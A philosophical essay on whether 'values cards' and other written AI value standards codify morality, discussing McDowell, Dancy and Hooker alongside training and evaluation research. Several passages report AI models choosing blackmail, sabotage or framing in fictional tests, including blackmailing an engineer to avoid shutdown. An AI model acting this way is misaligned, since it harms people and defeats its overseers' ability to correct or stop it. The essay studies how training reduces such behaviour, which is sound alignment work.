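| Average | 3.25 | 4.25 |

The full draft wins by a point, although the widow asked for the short one. How much this matters depends on how hard the developer trains. Developers usually penalise a model for moving far from its earlier behaviour. If β is the strength of that penalty, the ideal result of training is:

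new odds of the full draft = old odds × e^(lead in score ÷ β)

Suppose the model originally wrote the short draft 90% of the time. With β at 0.5, a one-point lead multiplies the odds of the full draft by about 7.4, and the model writes the short draft 55% of the time. With β at 0.25, the same lead multiplies the odds by about 55, and that falls to 14%.

If a card becomes a code anywhere in the procedure, it does so when the line scores are averaged. The lines don't specify how much each one counts, so the average supplies the weights. Nobody who worked on the card decided that details matter exactly as much as openings, and the developer chose β. Each score still involves some judgement, but once the scores exist, working out which draft wins takes only arithmetic.

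Lines that only direct attention support neither reply, so they cancel out of the comparison and don't affect the model unless the rater first decides which reply they favor. Training on line scores would therefore tend to keep the parts of a card that favor one kind of reply and lose the parts that leave the judgment to the reader.

### One rating or four

The developer doesn't have to average anything. Klingefjord and colleagues ask for a rating of how well a reply adheres to the value, and expect the attentional policies to help with it. That rating can record a rater's judgement instead of replacing it. A rater could keep all four lines in mind, picture the widow, and give the short draft the higher mark because an honest exchange with her would stop there.

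However, the rater was asked about the card, not about what the climber should say. A rater who marks the short draft higher only because it is kinder is no longer rating by "Honest Exchange". Sadler's university markers faced the same problem when an essay's quality didn't match its scores on the published criteria. A developer can tell raters to use their judgement freely, but that makes the ratings harder to trace back to the card.

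Klingefjord and colleagues also suggest a second method, which comes closer to a code. A model writes one reply for each card that applies in a context, and the developer treats replies written from higher-ranked cards as better. The reward model learns from these comparisons. Nobody needs to read the replies, so a clumsy reply based on the top card would count as better than a sensitive reply based on the next one. This method turns the graph's ranking, the part most vulnerable to McDowell's argument, directly into a reward. Klingefjord and colleagues say both methods need more work before anyone can tell whether they are viable.

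They do expect contexts to limit the damage from training too hard, because a model is less likely to push one value everywhere if each value applies only in certain contexts. They admit that the model could still overdo a value within a context. The widow's case is an example, because the card about honesty may well be the right one for most people who ask the climber what happened.

Gaps in the criteria also matter more in training than in grading. When Farrow and colleagues inserted serious errors into good medical answers, the scores often stayed the same. A developer who used those scores as rewards would not be training the model to avoid the errors.

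### Training so far

The Ritalin conversation in the 2024 paper came from GPT-4 instructed to use the cards, not from a model trained on them. Klingefjord and colleagues were then fine-tuning a model on a new, larger moral graph and expected to find out soon whether users preferred the model. A year later, Edelman and colleagues, a group that includes everyone who wrote the 2024 paper, still listed "few existing implementations" as one of the problems with the family of methods that includes the cards.

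Defenders of the cards can reply that training may be closer to McDowell's account of teaching, by examples and an "and so on", than to writing a code. The rated responses are the examples, and a card says something about why some are better than others. Training changes the model's tendencies, which no list of sentences describes fully, and the model doesn't look up a card's four lines before it answers. AI companies have reported more about training on other kinds of written values than about training on cards, and those results bear on this argument.

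This seems right about what a model ends up with, but a model that contains no code can still have learned from one. A pupil whose teacher marks strictly by a bad scheme will pick up the scheme without seeing it. In the widow's case, McDowell's teacher can correct the pupil for saying too much, but a teacher who went by the average of the line scores would correct the same pupil for saying too little. So the comparison with teaching works only if the ratings come from someone who is free to notice what the lines omit.

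The reply is also in tension with what the cards' developers say about other methods. Edelman and colleagues criticise constitutions and similar documents for relying on the "emergent interpretive abilities" of language models. They prefer "thick" models of value, which give values a definite structure, and they compare this structure to the way a grammar constrains language. But a grammar determines only which sentences are well formed, and a speaker must still judge which one to say to a widow. Likewise, a card's format determines what can count as a value, but a reader must still work out what the value requires. McDowell thinks all instruction depends on such a reader, so he would not call this a defect, but he would deny that the structure removes the dependence.

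### Examples with and without reasons

If training is a kind of teaching, it matters what the teacher says besides "do this". In *Teaching Claude Why* (2026), Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, compared several ways of teaching by training Claude Sonnet 4 on different sets of conversations. They measured how often it took the unethical option in tests involving blackmail, sabotaged research and framing someone for a crime. Earlier Claude models had sometimes behaved badly in fictional tests, for example by blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down.

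| Training conversations | Size (tokens of text) | Unethical choices |
|---|---|---|
| None added | – | 22% |
| Situations like the tests, where the assistant behaves well | 30 million | 15% |
| The same kind, where it also reasons about ethics | about 30 million | about 3% |
| More of the same, with reasoning | 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to users who face ethical dilemmas | 3 million | about 1% |

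The model in the second row is rather like the pupil who writes 1004. It was trained on roughly 10,000 examples in which the assistant always turned down the unethical option, yet it still took that option in 15% of the tests. The examples were consistent with the lesson the researchers wanted to teach, but they were also consistent with other lessons.

Including reasons in the training examples made a large difference. To get the better examples, the researchers gave the model extra instructions, such as to think carefully and be open about uncertainty, and then deleted the instructions before training. The remaining replies explained why the assistant wouldn't misbehave. The advice conversations worked as well with a small fraction of the text, even though the user faces the hard choice in them and the model only gives advice. The model trained on advice also did best on a broader assessment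 of misbehaviour. By contrast, Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic had trained on situations like the tests, almost never blackmailed anyone, but in situations far from its training it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5.

In other experiments, Kutasov and colleagues trained models on documents about the company's written description of Claude's values, together with fictional stories about AI systems that behave well. Training on a large set of these texts reduced the rate of blackmail from 65% to 19%. The stories were not about blackmail, and many described ordinary difficult conversations, including what the character thought and felt. The researchers don't know which features of the stories are responsible. They suspect that the characters' psychological health matters, but any stories about kind and ethical AI systems might have the same effect.

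This suggests that the interviews behind values cards may be better training material than the cards. The chatbot's questions invited stories and reasons like those that helped Claude, but the finished card leaves most of them out. The first line of "Honest Exchange" states its purpose, but a model might learn more from a line such as "DETAILS that paint a full picture" if it came with the owner's story about a time when details mattered.

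The results don't show that models can learn what McDowell thought uncodifiable. Blackmail and sabotage are close to the prohibitions that Reid defended, and "don't blackmail people" is a good rule that almost anyone can write down. A model could learn that rule thoroughly and still tell the widow too much. The comparison also doesn't perfectly isolate the effect of reasons, because replies that include them may be better in other ways.

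The researchers also relied on a written standard. To produce the advice conversations, they divided the description of Claude's values into sections and had Claude rewrite each reply to fit the relevant section as well as possible. When they skipped the rewriting, the rate of unethical choices rose to 19%. The text was therefore essential, but nobody turned it into a points system. Claude read a whole section alongside a whole conversation and wrote a better reply. A developer could use a values card the same way and avoid choosing weights for its lines, though a model that rewrote the short draft with "DETAILS" in view might still make it longer.

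In one experiment, the researchers trained a model on well-behaved replies preceded by an instruction to "stop at nothing to achieve your goals". Normally this instruction makes the model behave worse, but training with it reduced bad behaviour more than training without it. So what a model learns from an instruction can differ from the instruction's literal meaning. Finding out what a card has taught a model therefore requires looking at how the model behaves.

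### How far does the lesson carry?

Kutasov and colleagues accept that they "can't enumerate and train on every possible scenario", and McDowell would say much the same about writing rules. They hope a model will apply the lesson to new scenarios. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, a later document from the same company, Lindsey (2026) is more pessimistic, writing that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts.

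The two accounts are compatible. Kutasov and colleagues found that the effects of some kinds of training carried over to some very different tests, but they warn that their tests cannot rule out harmful behaviour elsewhere. They also found that variety helps, because adding descriptions of software tools to ordinary training conversations improved the model's behaviour in the tests, even though the conversations never required the tools.

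Poor generalisation is a bigger problem for the cards than for most written values, because the trial's moral graph came from only three user questions. If training on a card about distress changes only how a model talks about abortion and homework, the model has learned something narrower than the card's wording suggests, and nobody could tell how much narrower by reading the card. This would not turn the card into a code, because a code applies wherever its words do.

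### Documents that ask for judgement

The companies that train the leading models have moved towards asking for judgement in their own documents. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) sets out Anthropic's intentions for Claude's values and behaviour, and Anthropic says it plays "a crucial role in our training process". According to Axios' *How Anthropic teaches Claude to be "good"* (2026), the company is betting that a model trained to reason about values will be safer than one that only follows guardrails. Anthropic prefers judgement to rules in the constitution, but also includes lists of considerations for the model to weigh.

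The two fit together if the lists work like Dancy's checklist and leave the weighing to the reader. Yet a trained model will end up giving more weight to some considerations than others, whether or not anyone wrote the weights down. Leaving the weights out of the lists avoids codifying them, but it also makes it harder for an outsider to find out which weights the model learned.

OpenAI's Model Spec describes how its models should behave. In October 2026, OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* announced a version organised around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. The announcement also asked for "good judgment" in situations that a model's instructions "don't explicitly address". Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that care includes attending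 to the circumstances of the people affected. This is an instruction about what to attend to, and it's much more open than any line on "Honest Exchange".

*OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a passage in which the new Spec describes two opposite mistakes. A model that "follows instructions only literally" fails people in cases they didn't foresee, while one that "privately decides" what someone really wants substitutes its own judgement for theirs. If a user has written an angry email and might regret sending it, the model can point this out, but it should not treat its guess as the user's decision. The same approach applies to the Spec's own instructions, so OpenAI does not expect its text to settle every case. OpenAI's earlier *Our approach to the Model Spec* already told models to follow the "letter and spirit" of the instructions that take priority.

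Parts of the Spec are also openly defeasible. Users can explicitly override some of its principles, and its guidelines are weak defaults that a model can set aside when the context implies it should. These resemble Dancy's default reasons, except that a user's wishes can switch them off, whereas nobody's wishes alone decide whether cruelty counts against an act.

Mowshowitz nevertheless finds that the Spec consists of principles and rules of action, and contrasts it with the emphasis on character and virtue in Claude's constitution. OpenAI's use of the text supports that reading to some extent. In March, Guo and Wolfe (2026) presented tests of how well models follow the previous version in *Introducing Model Spec Evals*. They call the Spec a living document that changes as people find "new cases that require specification". McDowell would recognise this pattern, in which an author keeps finding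 cases that the text got wrong or left out. But a text revised this way can still be very useful, and a test of whether a model follows it need not be mechanical if whoever scores the test uses judgement.

Mowshowitz's main criticism is that in many of the new examples, several considerations all support the same answer, so the examples don't teach what the Spec wants in difficult cases. This is a serious weakness if the examples are supposed to convey an "and so on", because a pupil who sees only easy cases can't tell which consideration was decisive. The widow and her sister-in-law would make a better pair of examples, because the main difference between them is how much each wants to hear.

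A values card is shorter and more specific than these documents, and its lines come from members of the public. Its specificity makes it easier to score replies against than a word like "care", and therefore easier to turn into a scoring rule. The companies' longer texts have more room for explanations and examples, which seem to be what helps a model in unfamiliar situations. But the public has less say in the values in those texts, and they contain no short list to check a reply against.

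### Can a model go on in the same way?

McDowell's pupil understands an "and so on" because he shares a way of life with his teacher. A language model has no childhood or friends, but it has learned from a great deal of text in which people call things cruel, kind, funny or similar, and argue about it. If the way people use words reflects their sense of which things are similar, a model may have picked up much of that sense. Models also follow everyday requests that can't be interpreted from dictionary definitions alone, such as making a letter warmer but not gushing.

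But a model can also learn the wrong way to go on from human writing. Kutasov and colleagues think that Claude treated the blackmail tests as the opening of a dramatic story and behaved as an AI in science fiction might. It did worse when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. Models trained on the documents also gave different answers when asked what "you" think than when asked what Claude thinks, and a gap remained even in Claude Opus 4.5. People also know how a film villain would go on, but they rarely take that as guidance when a friend is in trouble. A model that has learned human responses has learned the villain's too, so it also has to respond as a decent person would when the cues suggest a thriller.

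No test could prove that a model told to keep adding 2 will never write 1004 after 1000. McDowell argued that nobody can prove this about a person either, so a critic who demands a guarantee from models asks for more than we have from each other. But we have long experience of how people who learned kindness in one part of life behave in others. We have little such experience with models, and the evidence that their training often fails to carry over is a reason to ask for tests in unfamiliar cases.

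One useful test would be to train two models on the same conversations. For the first model, raters would score replies against each line of a card. For the second, the card's owner would judge whether each reply was honest in the way they meant. Both models would answer new pairs of messages like those from the widow and her sister-in-law, where people agree that the two replies should differ but the card's lines don't distinguish them. If only the second model handled the pairs well, the line scores would have turned the card into a rule that its owner didn't intend. If both did well, the models would be supplying judgement that isn't on the card. If neither did, the problem would be less the card's format than what models can learn from ratings.

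The researchers could also correct a model once, by telling it that its draft for the widow said too much, and then see how it writes to other people. A person who understood the correction would say less to others who want little detail but would still tell the sister-in-law everything. If the model became brief with everyone, it would have learned a new rule.

Asking the models to explain their replies would add only limited evidence, because a model that cites "OPENINGS I can create for my conversation partner" may have chosen its reply for some other reason. Lindsey reports that newer Claude models are better at solving problems without writing out their reasoning, and that researchers at Anthropic increasingly want to inspect a model's internal activity directly.

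### Machines that follow rules

Philosophers had used uncodifiability as an argument about machines before this training existed. In 2015, Duncan Purves, Ryan Jenkins and Bradley Strawser argued against autonomous weapons partly on the ground that moral judgement cannot be reduced to rules. They argued that a machine that can only follow rules cannot exercise the judgement that killing in war requires.

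Learned models weaken the second step of this argument. Nobody writes down the rules by which a language model classifies an email as angry, so a model might learn to act on a moral outlook even if that outlook can't be codified. But this doesn't show that any model has the judgement in question. And a developer who rewards a model for its score on a fixed list reintroduces rules through training.

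Purves, Jenkins and Strawser had a second objection, which doesn't depend on codes. They argued that even a machine that always did the right thing would not do it for the right reasons. McDowell's kind person comforts a friend because the situation calls for it, while a model might write the same words because similar words scored well. Kutasov and colleagues found that examples with reasons work better than examples without them, but the reasons in their data are explanations the assistant gives a user. A model could learn to give excellent explanations without acting on them.

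## If the cards do codify values, is that a fault?

A user can't tell from a model's explanation, however good, whether the model acted on it. This is one reason to want a written standard to check the model against. McDowell and Dancy would expect any written code to serve that purpose badly. Generalists are more hopeful, and if they are right, a values card that codifies a value may be an achievement rather than a mistake.

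### Rules with the exceptions built in

According to Dancy's holism, a consideration that counts in favour of an action in one case may count against it in another. This does not by itself rule out a code, which Schroeder (2007) finds obvious in *A Matter of Principle*. For any consideration, a rule could divide all possible cases into those where the consideration counts in favour of an action, those where it counts against, and those where it makes no difference. Holism would then be true, and the rule would still have no exceptions.

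Väyrynen, in *Reasons and Moral Principles*, gives the example of a promise, which is a reason to do what was promised unless it came from deception or duress. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, McKeever and Ridge find the same structure in Kant, so one of the most famous defenders of principles may have been a holist about happiness. On their reading, Kant thinks that someone's happiness counts in favour of an action when pursuing it is consistent with the categorical imperative, and otherwise counts for nothing. The pleasure a thief would get from stolen money is then no reason at all to steal it, rather than a small reason that something else outweighs.

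The climber could write a rule about details in the same way, with an exception for listeners who don't want them. McDowell would expect the rule to keep needing new exceptions, while a generalist would say the list of exceptions must end.

Dancy replied that if reasons behave holistically, any principles that fitted them would be "cosmic accidents". Generalists answer that this depends on what goodness is. If being good simply is being a pleasure without malice, it is no accident that pleasure counts in favour of an action except when it is malicious. The dispute matters for AI models because they meet cases that nobody has met before. An accidental pattern could guide a model well in familiar conversations, but there would be no assurance that it would hold in new ones.

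In his review of Dancy's book for Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, Timothy Chappell argues that even explanations of a single event depend on generalisations. A doctor will accept that a man passed out because he breathed chloroform from a swab, but would question the same explanation if the swab held honey. The chloroform explanation is complete only because chloroform normally has this effect. Similarly, "I stopped because she had heard enough" explains what the climber did because that is normally a reason to stop.

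Dancy denies that regularities like these are principles, because they don't determine the moral status of every action or guide people in exceptional cases. Chappell, who calls Elizabeth Anscombe an arch-generalist, objects that this standard would make even her a particularist. A values card could hardly contain more than such regularities, so whether it contains principles depends partly on how much we demand of a principle.

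Schroeder suspects that Dancy is really arguing against the idea that nothing can be a reason unless something is a reason in its own right, whatever the circumstances. Someone can reject that idea and still have a completely general theory. For example, a believer may hold that wrong acts are wrong only because God forbids them, so that no act is wrong in itself. Schroeder also points to Jeff Horty's formal model, in which enablers, defeaters and intensifiers all follow general principles. So a person could agree with Dancy that details never count in their own right and still look for the rule about when they count.

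### Is there a finite pattern to find?

McKeever and Ridge argue that there must be such rules, because a person with practical wisdom who has all the facts can tell what is right even in a case unlike any she has seen. They think she could do this only if a fairly small number of things can be moral reasons and a fairly small number can defeat each of them, since otherwise she would never finish checking. She doesn't need to have the rules in mind, just as someone can reason logically without ever stating a rule of logic.

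Schroeder is not convinced. McKeever and Ridge themselves accept that almost anything can be evidence for a belief and almost anything can undermine that evidence, yet people still know things. A detective can know who the murderer is without a finite list of everything that might have misled her, so perhaps people can know what is right without one too. Schroeder also sees no need to believe that anyone could judge every new case correctly, although he thinks McKeever and Ridge do better when they discuss how people engage with fiction. Uri Leibowitz, whose view the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also describes, holds that moral wisdom is a wide-ranging skill that can fail in utterly new circumstances.

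Leibowitz's view seems the most plausible, since even very wise people have learned from a limited range of situations. It allows for large regularities in what they have learned without requiring a complete set of rules. Even a finite pattern might be too large for anyone to write down. Children learn English in a few years, but linguists have never produced a grammar that covers everything a fluent speaker knows. If McKeever and Ridge are right, revising the cards might bring them closer to a complete code, but four lines would still be a very small part of it.

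### What is a reason, if no formula combines reasons?

Berker (2007), in *Particular Reasons*, raises a different objection to particularism. He takes particularists such as Dancy to accept both holism and the claim that no finite formula leads from the reasons for and against an action to a verdict on it. He argues that anyone who accepts both cannot say what a reason is.

He compares reasons to forces in physics. We understand what it means for one particle to pull another because the pull stays the same whatever other particles are nearby, and because separate pulls add up to a total force. If a third particle could change every pull, and no formula described how pulls combined, it would be unclear what a single pull was.

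Reasons raise the same problem. If a reason is whatever would decide the matter if nothing else were relevant, then it counts the same way everywhere, which holism denies. We could instead define a reason as something whose removal would weaken the case for acting, but Dancy has a counterexample. Friendship can be a reason to help someone, even if helping a person who wasn't a friend would be better still.

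A third option is that a reason is something that counts towards an action's being right. This makes sense if we add reasons up, but not with every formula. Suppose the climber scores the widow's pain at −3, as a reason against saying more, and openness at 2, as a reason in favour:

- If he adds the scores, he gets −3 + 2 = −1, and her pain counts against speaking.
- If he squares the first score before adding, he gets 9 + 2 = 11, and her pain counts in favour of speaking.
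- If he multiplies the scores, he gets −6. But if openness also counted against speaking, at −2, he would get +6, and two reasons against speaking would together favour it.

Particularists therefore need every reason for an action to raise the total and every reason against it to lower the total. Berker asks how they could know this about a formula they think nobody can write. They could accept that a finite formula exists, but then they would have to debate, as utilitarians do, whether the right action needs the highest total or only a high enough one. He thinks they would do better to stop treating separate reasons as basic and say that the whole situation makes an action right. But holism is a claim about separate reasons, so they would lose their main argument.

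This is a serious problem for Dancy but less of one for McDowell, who already describes seeing the whole situation, with one fact standing out, rather than adding up weighted reasons. It doesn't help the cards much either, because a card lists separate things to attend to, and these make poor criteria if nothing in a situation counts separately. The list could still help someone take in the whole situation.

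### Gerry and Patty

Even if particularism were as plausible as its rivals, people might have reason to prefer neighbours with principles. Hooker (1999), in *Moral Particularism—Wrong and Bad*, describes a farmer choosing between two strangers, Gerry and Patty. Each promises to help him with his harvest next month if he helps with theirs now. He can make only one deal, and he will go bankrupt if the person he helps doesn't turn up. Neither the law nor fear for their reputation will make them keep their word, and he knows only their moral views.

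Gerry thinks breaking a promise always counts against an action, unless the promise was immoral or someone got it by coercion or deception. He would break his word to protect a relative or friend from death or serious injury, but not to spend the week working for Oxfam. A one-in-a-million risk would be too small and a one-in-two risk would be enough, but it isn't clear where between them the threshold lies. Patty is a particularist, so she thinks any fact at all might deprive her promise of its force. Hooker says the farmer should clearly choose Gerry.

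Hooker's argument doesn't assume that Patty will judge badly. Someone who never broke a promise would be more reliable than Gerry, even though Hooker thinks such a person would sometimes act wrongly. He claims that if two moral views are otherwise equally plausible, the fact that one of them lets strangers trust each other counts heavily in its favour.

Dancy replies that we can rely on people "by and large to do what is right in the circumstances", and that we don't need principles to predict what they will do. Chappell applies this to Hooker's pair, Patty and Gerry. Patty is predictable if she reliably judges the reasons correctly. To predict her, outsiders need to know how such judgements usually go, just as they need to know Gerry's principles to predict him. Chappell still thinks Gerry is easier to predict, and this seems right, particularly when the person predicting has a different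 idea of good judgement from Patty's.

But Gerry is predictable mostly because he has a short list of exceptions. The belief that breaking a promise always counts against an action doesn't determine how much it counts. If Gerry believed only that, he might skip the harvest for a concert and feel slightly guilty. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that generalists who allow for hedges and judgement have to show that people with hedged principles are more predictable than people with judgement alone.

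Many card lines are like this less reliable Gerry, because they favour one side without specifying how strongly or up to what point. Someone who reads "Honest Exchange" learns that a model will lean towards giving details, but not when it will stop. Hooker's argument therefore supports firm commitments with few exceptions more than it supports values cards.

### Trusting a system that millions of people use

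Dancy's answer works best among people who know each other. Hooker says he would trust his own particularist friends, though he suspects they live by general principles without realising it. A person asking a model for advice for the first time is more like the farmer, because they have no personal connection to the model.

In some ways, though, people can know a model better than the farmer could know Patty. A developer can offer it the same deal ten thousand times, changing one fact each time. If it nearly always keeps its word, and breaks it only when someone is in danger, then its behavior is predictable even if no one has written down its values. Testing a model can therefore teach people some of what they would learn about a person through acquaintance.

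However, testing covers only the cases that testers thought of, and most users have to take the results on trust. Developers also replace their models often, and a good record for one version is only weak evidence about the next. A model may also repeat a misjudgement in every similar conversation, whereas only one farmer suffers if Patty misjudges a promise. A written standard can stay the same across versions, and outsiders can use it to test models themselves.

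A written standard will help users only if the model follows it. As Hooker remarks, a man can sincerely think of himself as kind and be ruthless. A company can just as sincerely publish "Honest Exchange" while its model misleads people. So for a system used by millions, a written standard and tests together are a stronger basis for trust than either alone.

### Why write values down at all?

Klingefjord and colleagues think leaving values implicit in a model "could work", but object that nobody could then know the values or ensure they were better than average. The first objection is overstated, because people can learn a good deal about a model's values from its behaviour. But behaviour alone doesn't show what the developer was aiming for or who agreed to it. Klingefjord and colleagues want anyone to be able to check how a value got into the alignment target and which values were relevant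 to a particular reply. If the standard is only "be wise", the widow can complain that a reply was unwise, and the company can disagree. If the company has published a card, she can point to the line about details and ask who chose it and why it applied to her.

Stephen Darwall's defence of principles supports this. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he thinks people need principles they can state publicly to hold each other to account. Particularists can answer that people can hold each other to account by discussing the reasons in the case at hand. That is often true between friends, but a company can't discuss millions of conversations one by one with the people affected, so the public needs something more general to argue about.

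Writing values down can also make it harder for a company to favour itself. Suppose a company earns more when people talk to its model for longer. Its staff may come to believe, sincerely, that long conversations are good for lonely users. Generalists think principles adopted in advance help against this kind of self-deception. Dancy's remedy is to look again at the case, "as hard as one can". He is right that principles can fail too, but a company with money at stake has little incentive to look that hard.

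The second objection, about average values, gives less support to writing values down. Putting a mediocre value on a card doesn't improve it, and participants are supposed to find wiser ones by voting. But writing does let critics see a poor value and argue for a better one.

### Keeping an incomplete record in its place

The cards can have all of these benefits even if McDowell is right. A hospital chart leaves out most of what a good nurse knows about a patient, but the night shift would be worse off without it. It becomes dangerous when someone treats the patient from the chart alone. Similarly, an incomplete public record of a value can be worth having as long as nobody treats it as the whole value. A company would have to do several things to prevent that, beyond stating that the record is incomplete.

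Its auditors would need to judge separately whether a reply followed the card and whether it was good. The short draft for the widow would do badly on the first question and well on the second. The company should publish both results and, where they conflict, train the model towards the good reply. The people judging whether a reply is good should not see the card, at least at first.

Each card should also come with cases in which following it would be a mistake. Next to "DETAILS that paint a full picture", the company could print the stories of the widow and her sister-in-law, without turning them into extra lines on the card. Readers would then have examples to work from. When someone complains about a reply, the company should not be able to settle the complaint by showing that the model followed the card.

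Some commitments don't belong on a card. If users need to know that a model will not pass on what they tell it, the company should state that as a separate rule and list any exceptions, as Gerry could for his promises. Otherwise the freedom to depart from a card would undermine the trust that Hooker wanted principles to provide.

That freedom has its own risks. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that in other fields, much of the evidence comparing rules with expert judgement favours the rules. Those results may not apply to comforting a widow, where there is no agreed outcome to measure, but they are a reason not to assume that every departure from a card is wise. A company could also use "judgement" as an excuse to ignore a card whenever it was inconvenient. It should therefore publish its departures with the reasons for them, and let outsiders review a sample.

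The number of good replies that go against a card would also be informative. If auditors read thousands of varied replies and found none, the card might be complete, but McDowell gives us reason to doubt that. More probably, the auditors would have started to judge by the card alone.
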